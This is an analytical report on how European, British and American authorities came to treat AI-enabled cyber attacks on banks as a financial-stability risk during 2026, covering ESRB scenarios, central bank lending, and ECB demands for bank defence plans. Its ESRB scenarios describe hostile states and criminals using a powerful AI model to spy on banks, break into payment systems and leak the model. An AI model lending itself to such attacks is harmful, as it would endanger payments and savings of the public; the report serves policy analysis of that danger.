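The IMF focused more on simultaneous attacks after Mythos Preview was announced. In 2024, Barbosa and colleagues had written mainly about a severe incident at one major institution. They reported that most direct losses from cyber attacks were small, around $0.5 million, but that the risk of losses of $2.5 billion or more had grown. In May 2026, the IMF described cyber risk as increasingly about "correlated failures". It warned that an attack on many institutions at once could stop payments, cause cash shortages and force firms to sell assets quickly, which would reduce the value of the same assets held by others. The IMF did not estimate how likely this was or how much it would cost. It also noted that countries with fewer resources may suffer more, because attackers look for weak defences.

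In July 2026, the ESRB used three hypothetical scenarios to illustrate the danger. It assigned them no probabilities and wrote that they were meant to aid discussion, not to make predictions.

In the mildest scenario, criminals cripple several cryptocurrency firms and attack small banks and other lenders, and the authorities have to wind up or restructure one bank. Customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs and drives away more money. This is a slow run, but most of the money stays within the banking system, so the main effect is that large banks grow.

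In another scenario, foreign intelligence services use the models to spy. Within three months they have hidden access to most of the EU's large banks and financial authorities. Payments continue and customers notice nothing. Over the following years, foreign competitors profit from the stolen information, and European banks lose business. The harm is gradual and is not a financial crisis in the usual sense.

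Only the last scenario ends in systemic disruption. A hostile state obtains a powerful model, and intelligence agencies wrongly expect it to attack military and energy targets. The state instead breaks into payment, clearing and settlement systems and prepares a disinformation campaign to frighten the public. When it can no longer hide its activity, it attacks the systems and launches the campaign at the same time. It also leaks the model, so criminals and activists join in. The backup arrangements can't cope with so many attacks, and the EU's financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

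The ESRB's scenario combines nearly every channel, so it is useful for planning an exercise, but it is weak evidence. The systemic outcome requires a capable attacker, an intelligence failure, undetected break-ins and inadequate backups, and the ESRB assumes all four. It does not calculate how much of the payment system would have to stop, or for how long, before lending largely stopped.

### Whether central banks could contain it

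No cyber incident has yet caused a systemic financial crisis. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, and the ESRB (2020) built its account "in the absence of historical precedents". Attacks have been common, however, and financial firms reported about $12 billion in direct losses from cyber incidents between 2004 and 2023. The theft from Binance in October 2026 alone was worth about half that amount, but a theft from one cryptocurrency exchange doesn't stop banks from paying each other.

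Central banks have dealt with serious outages before. In 1985 a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver large quantities of securities it owed. The Fed lent it $23 billion, according to Duffie and Younger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some banks in Manhattan could not send payments, and others held theirs back because they weren't sure what payments they would receive. The Fed supplied extra reserves. Its lending and longer opening hours also helped contain the cyberattack that Kotidis and Schreft studied.

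Central bank lending is a strong answer to the first channel, in which one bank traps other banks' cash. A central bank can replace that cash without finding the money elsewhere, because it creates reserves by lending them. Even the $1 trillion shortfall on day five of the pre-mortem equaled only about a fifth of the Fed's balance sheet at the time.

Lending is less useful against the other channels. The Fed's regular lending is for banks that are short of cash but solvent, and nobody can tell whether a bank is solvent if its ledger is unreliable. The bank must also have arranged access and pledged assets as security beforehand, which some small banks may not have done. American law prevents the Fed from making an emergency loan to a single securities dealer, though it can open a lending scheme for many dealers. Lending also can't restore a clearing system or convince customers that their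 balances are right.

The ESRB cautions that the system's stability has relied on attacks "rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping", and on coordinated attacks being expensive. In each of the reassuring cases, most of the system was untouched and could help. Other banks had cash to lend, other brokers could clear trades, and the Fed could concentrate on one problem. If AI makes attacks cheap enough for many to succeed in the same week, the historical record is a poor guide. The New York Fed's *Navigating the Complex Landscape of Cyber Risk to Financial Stability* (2026) reports that speakers at a conference that April similarly warned that a fairly benign record means only that a large loss hasn't happened yet.

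Attackers also choose when to strike, whereas storms and software faults happen regardless of market conditions. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) point out that the target and timing of a cyber attack are not random. Someone who wanted to cause a panic could wait until depositors were nervous and banks were already losing money, as several American banks were in March 2023.

But simultaneous failures may not be enough to cause a crisis, since the CrowdStrike outage hit many banks at once without causing one. A crisis seems to need something more, most plausibly doubt about the accuracy of financial records or the loss of a system that has no substitute. Nothing published about Mythos Preview shows that it could cause either at a well-defended institution, and overlapping attacks are also still a forecast.

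Banks and authorities have some control over how long a disruption lasts. In the pre-mortem, the shortfall grew about eightfold between the first day and the fifth. In the real attack, the disruption fell sharply once the provider reconnected some clients. Patricia Mosser of Columbia University told the April conference that the industry may not be doing badly at prevention, and that any extra time would be best spent on resilience and recovery.

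## How authorities came to treat cyber risk as a financial-stability matter

A bank can plan its own recovery from an attack, but not the recovery of a whole country's payments. Regulators likewise leave operational risks to a bank and its supervisor, while central banks, supervisors and finance ministries deal jointly with risks to financial stability. During 2026, European and British authorities increasingly treated AI-enabled attacks on banks as a stability risk. The idea was at least six years old, but Mythos Preview made the matter more urgent.

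### What the change of category means in practice

Suppose three banks each pay out a fifth of a country's wages using the same payment program, and someone finds a flaw in it. Ordinary supervision treats this as three separate problems. Each board is responsible for repairing its own bank's copy, and the bank's supervisor checks that it does. In the EU the legal basis is DORA, which requires every bank to have a board-approved framework for managing technology risk, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). A supervisor that finds shortcomings can order the bank to correct them. Claudia Buch of the ECB said it follows up more intensively on more serious shortcomings, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026).

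Suppose each bank has shown it can restore payments within 24 hours, which is all its supervisor requires. If all three fail together on payday, 60% of the country's wages arrive a day late, but the economy might be able to cope with only a 12-hour delay. A supervisor who looks at one bank at a time won't see the problem, because each bank has met its target.

The ESRB proposed tools for such cases in February 2023, described in Debrecen Sun's *ESRB publishes report on advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2023). One is to set a limit on how much disruption the whole system can tolerate, like the 12 hours in the example. Another is a common test, in which authorities examine how well the whole financial system would respond to and recover from one severe but plausible incident.

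Testing firms together can expose mistakes that separate tests miss. The Bank of England ran a joint test of financial markets, unrelated to cyber attacks. Breeden said in April that it had found that, under stress, banks often cut funding by more than the firms they dealt with had expected. A firm's plan may look sound only because it assumes that other firms will behave helpfully.

| | Operational risk | Financial-stability risk |
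|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The bank's board, under its supervisor | Several authorities together |
| What they examine | One bank's systems, suppliers and recovery plan | Services the economy needs and suppliers that many firms share |
| What they can do | Order the bank to fix shortcomings | Run common tests, coordinate a response, issue warnings |
| Main weakness | Can miss failures at many banks at once | Often depends on supervisors to give the orders |

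Treating cyber risk as a financial-stability matter can also affect how soon a firm should act. Banks will need new encryption if quantum computers can break today's, and guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sets deadlines of 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest. In November the Bank of England said the firms most important to the financial system should aim to finish earlier, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The failure of such a firm would hurt more people, even if the firm faced no more danger than others.

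### Cyber risk before Mythos Preview

In February 2020 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published *Systemic cyber risk*, which said that the speed, scale and malicious intent of attacks could help damage spread through the financial system. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended that EU authorities set up a framework for coordinating their response to a major cross-border cyber incident, and they did so.

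The ESRB had also written about AI before Mythos, in its annual report of July 2025. It expected attackers to use AI for more sophisticated attacks and warned that large incidents could damage key economic functions and erode confidence. According to RTP's *Ciberataques a bancos com uso de IA exigem "atenção significativa"*, banks under ECB supervision reported more cyber incidents in 2024 than in any earlier year on record.

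American officials and researchers had also worked on the subject for years. The New York Fed and Columbia University held the seventh conference in a series on it on 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic's announcement (New York Fed, *2026 State-of-the-Field Conference on Cyber Risk to Financial Stability*, 2026).

On the same day in London, Breeden gave the speech that named three main vulnerabilities in the financial system and left out cyber attacks. The omission is weak evidence that the Bank of England's stability officials did not yet take the threat seriously, because the speech was about crises that grow out of heavy borrowing and opaque markets, and a cyber attack can happen without either. By October, Breeden was saying that AI posed a "systemic risk" to the global financial system, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026).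 She also said that cyber was "always" what kept her up at night, which suggests that her concern predated the April speech.

The ESRB acknowledged in July that most cyber incidents in finance had been treated as local events at single institutions. That was reasonable because the damage had usually stayed at the institution attacked. Authorities could therefore call cyber risk systemic in their reports and still leave nearly every incident to one bank and its supervisor. Mythos Preview arguably made that approach harder to defend, because it might make successful attacks common and simultaneous.

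Concern about cyber risk would probably have grown somewhat even without the model. Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, cited about 800 publicly disclosed attacks in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. Nearly 200 were in the euro area, a sixfold increase, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). These figures may exaggerate the rise if victims have become more willing to disclose attacks, but the increase came entirely before Mythos Preview.

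### From "elevated" to "severe"

The ESRB's General Board, which includes the ECB, national central banks and supervisors, rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June. The announcement, ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), gives no criteria for the ratings and does not name Mythos. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's rival model are still the most likely reason for the higher rating, because the change came between two quarterly meetings and the formal warning that the board adopted on 25 June is entirely about advanced AI models and cites no new attack on a bank. Systemic cyber risk had been a category since long before these models.

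In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, published on 7 July 2026, the ESRB called the models "a source of systemic risks to the financial system" and argued that no fully effective framework existed for reducing the danger. It wrote that defensive efforts by single institutions would not be enough, and that banks, authorities, AI companies, software makers and the maintainers of open-source code had to coordinate their response.

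The board included the authorities themselves among the weak points, because they have to keep updating their stress tests and their demands on banks as the models improve. It also asked for measures to give the EU timely access to new models. It argued that the EU's single market in finance would fragment if only some countries or some kinds of institution had access, a concern that a supervisor responsible for one bank would have little reason to raise.

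The warning is legally weak. It is "of a general nature" and gives no bank an order or a deadline. Under EU law, those who receive an ESRB *recommendation* must act on it or explain why they haven't, but a warning carries no such duty. The 2021 recommendation produced a working framework for coordination. In response to the 2026 warning, the Central Bank of Cyprus said that it would monitor developments and expected the firms it supervises to take all necessary measures, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). The ESRB promised to reassess the danger every quarter and consider further action.

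### The plans that banks had to submit by 31 October

The ECB made the specific demands as a banking supervisor. It had called large banks to an urgent meeting in May, where it planned to encourage American lenders with access to Mythos Preview to share their findings with European banks without access. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, said at the time that existing concerns about cyber security had become more urgent, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*.

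On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, Buch wrote to the heads of the banks that the ECB supervises directly, telling them to take "immediate and proactive measures" against AI-enabled attacks (ECB, 2026). Each bank had until 31 October to submit a plan setting out who would do what, with what resources and by when. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the order also covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

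The ECB saw the models as making banks' existing risks larger and faster-moving, not as creating entirely new categories of risk, and it held each bank's management primarily responsible for the response, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). Each bank sent its plan to its usual supervisory team. Smaller banks, which national authorities supervise, did not have to submit a plan, though lawyers expected them to face similar demands later.

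The ECB postponed its annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up staff for the plans. The delay is sensible, but the questionnaire also provides the ECB's figures on how many banks depend on systems that suppliers no longer support. The ECB has told banks to replace those systems and will now have to wait longer for new data on them.

The system-wide part of the exercise was to begin after the deadline. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reports that the ECB intended to examine each of about 110 plans and then compare them. Comparing plans can reveal problems that don't show up in any single plan. For example, if sixty banks all plan to call in the same security company after an attack, each plan may look reasonable, but the company can't help them all at once.

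Few results have been published so far. On 9 November Buch told euro-area finance ministers that the ECB was "now assessing these plans" to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). Her statement does not show how good the plans were or how much of the work banks had done. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026) points out that the October deadline was for submitting plans, and that its passing does not prove that every bank submitted a complete one.

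On 19 November the ECB published the results of its annual review of 108 large banks, which found shortcomings in cyber security, the management of outside suppliers or technology controls at 92% of them, according to Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*. The figure suggests that the banks had plenty to fix, but it covers a broad group of weaknesses and comes from the regular review, so it isn't an assessment of the October plans. The ECB imposed about half as many new corrective measures as in 2025. That total covers every kind of problem, including bad lending, so it doesn't show whether the ECB was stricter or more lenient about cyber security.

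### How Britain and the United States responded

Andrew Bailey presented the Bank of England's half-yearly stability report on the same day as the ECB's letter. He called the European warning "sensible" but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts", according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. He wanted banks and officials to meet and share what they knew about vulnerabilities. A bank may speak more openly about its flaws at such a meeting than in a document that its supervisor will compare with its rivals' documents. But without a public deadline, outsiders can't judge whether the work is late.

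In August, Bailey also wrote to finance officials of the G20 group of large economies, warning that advanced models could endanger finance worldwide by letting attackers strike more targets, more quickly and at lower cost. He said that firms needed stronger defences, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). This warning was more precise than his April remark about cracking "the whole cyber risk world open". But the Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, can't give orders to any country's banks.

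By October British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine *bare metal recovery*, a separate set of systems that can take over if attackers have compromised the main ones. Breeden wanted core services to have this option and wanted the planning to cover the whole financial system. A bank that rebuilds its ledger in a day still can't pay anyone if other banks refuse to connect to it for fear of infection, or if the payment system is down.

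Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve put much more weight on leaving banks free to innovate. In April she argued that supervisors should adapt their existing approach and regularly check that their guidance didn't keep banks from using new tools. The Fed and two other American regulators had just clarified that their guidance on banks' statistical models does not apply to generative AI, and were also simplifying their guidance on outside suppliers. In July she called for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI.

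A serious security argument for this position is that banks need AI to find their own flaws before attackers do, and that a small bank may give up on a useful tool if approval takes a year. The ESRB accepts part of this argument, writing that rules on testing and approving changes can slow down defenders. Bowman also acknowledged that banks of all sizes were worried about their lack of access to Mythos Preview, and described the meeting that Bessent and Powell held with the largest banks as "extremely beneficial".

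The contrast between Europe and the United States is partly due to subject matter, since Buch was writing about attacks on banks while Bowman was mostly discussing how banks should use AI. The United States also has a body whose job is to watch for risks to its whole financial system, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, and Bowman spoke at one of its roundtables.

Bowman and the ESRB do disagree about what supervisors should look for. Bowman said the Fed was prioritizing matters that lead to a bank's failure. In the example of the three banks and the late wages, no bank has to fail, and all three might still have plenty of capital. A supervisor who follows Bowman's priority strictly could rank the shared payment program below a portfolio of bad loans. The ESRB would want someone to examine the program because all three banks depend on it. Bowman could reply that even with coordination,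 each bank still has to do the repairs.

### Whether the label adds powers or urgency

Treating cyber risk as a financial-stability matter has so far mostly added urgency. The ECB could demand plans because DORA already made each bank responsible for its own technology. The ESRB likewise pointed to existing laws and an existing coordination framework, and didn't propose a new law, although it had found that no current framework was fully effective. According to InfoCom, the ECB had planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply, though it could follow up with individual banks.

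Regulators have not asked banks to hold much more capital, either. The ECB's overall requirement and guidance for core capital rose only from 11.2% of risk-weighted assets in 2026 to 11.3% for 2027. On 26 November the Bank of England reported that AI agents and open-weight models had made cyber risk more prominent for financial stability. The same day, it proposed changes that would reduce large British banks' capital requirements by about half a percentage point, according to Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından küresel finans uyarısı! Üç risk aynı anda tetiklenebilir* (2026). The proposal is compatible with the warning because more capital would not get a failed payment system running again.

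Even in financial-stability reports, officials still describe cyber risk partly in terms of operational risk. The headline risks in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, were the high valuations of AI companies, government debt and geopolitical tension. In the foreword, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that cyber threats and dependence on a few suppliers amplified "operational risk". But the review also devoted a chapter to AI and cyber security. A year earlier, the ECB's concerns about AI had centred on share prices, according to Vesti.bg's *ЕЦБ предупреди за опасни кибератаки с ИИ*.

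Some useful measures depend on thinking about the whole system. In the November chapter, Wendelborn examined an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, which users in more than sixty countries reported. Few of those reports concerned financial services, but the case shows how a fault in one database service can spread to everything built on it. The ECB also suggested telling customers to keep "sufficient cash" in case their bank was affected, according to CNA. That advice helps people buy food during an outage, but it might start a run if only one bank gave it.

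The largest gap is in authority over companies outside finance. Financial regulators can't make an AI company delay a model or make volunteers patch a free library. Bailey said in November that countries, including China, should cooperate to test new AI models before and after release. In the EU, other laws provide some of the powers that financial regulators lack. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and hardware to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, but it does not apply in full until December 2027. The AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in the Act covers many kinds of large-scale harm, not just harm to the financial system. The European Commission decides which additional models to designate. The ESRB thinks that enforcing the AI Act could address some of its concerns.
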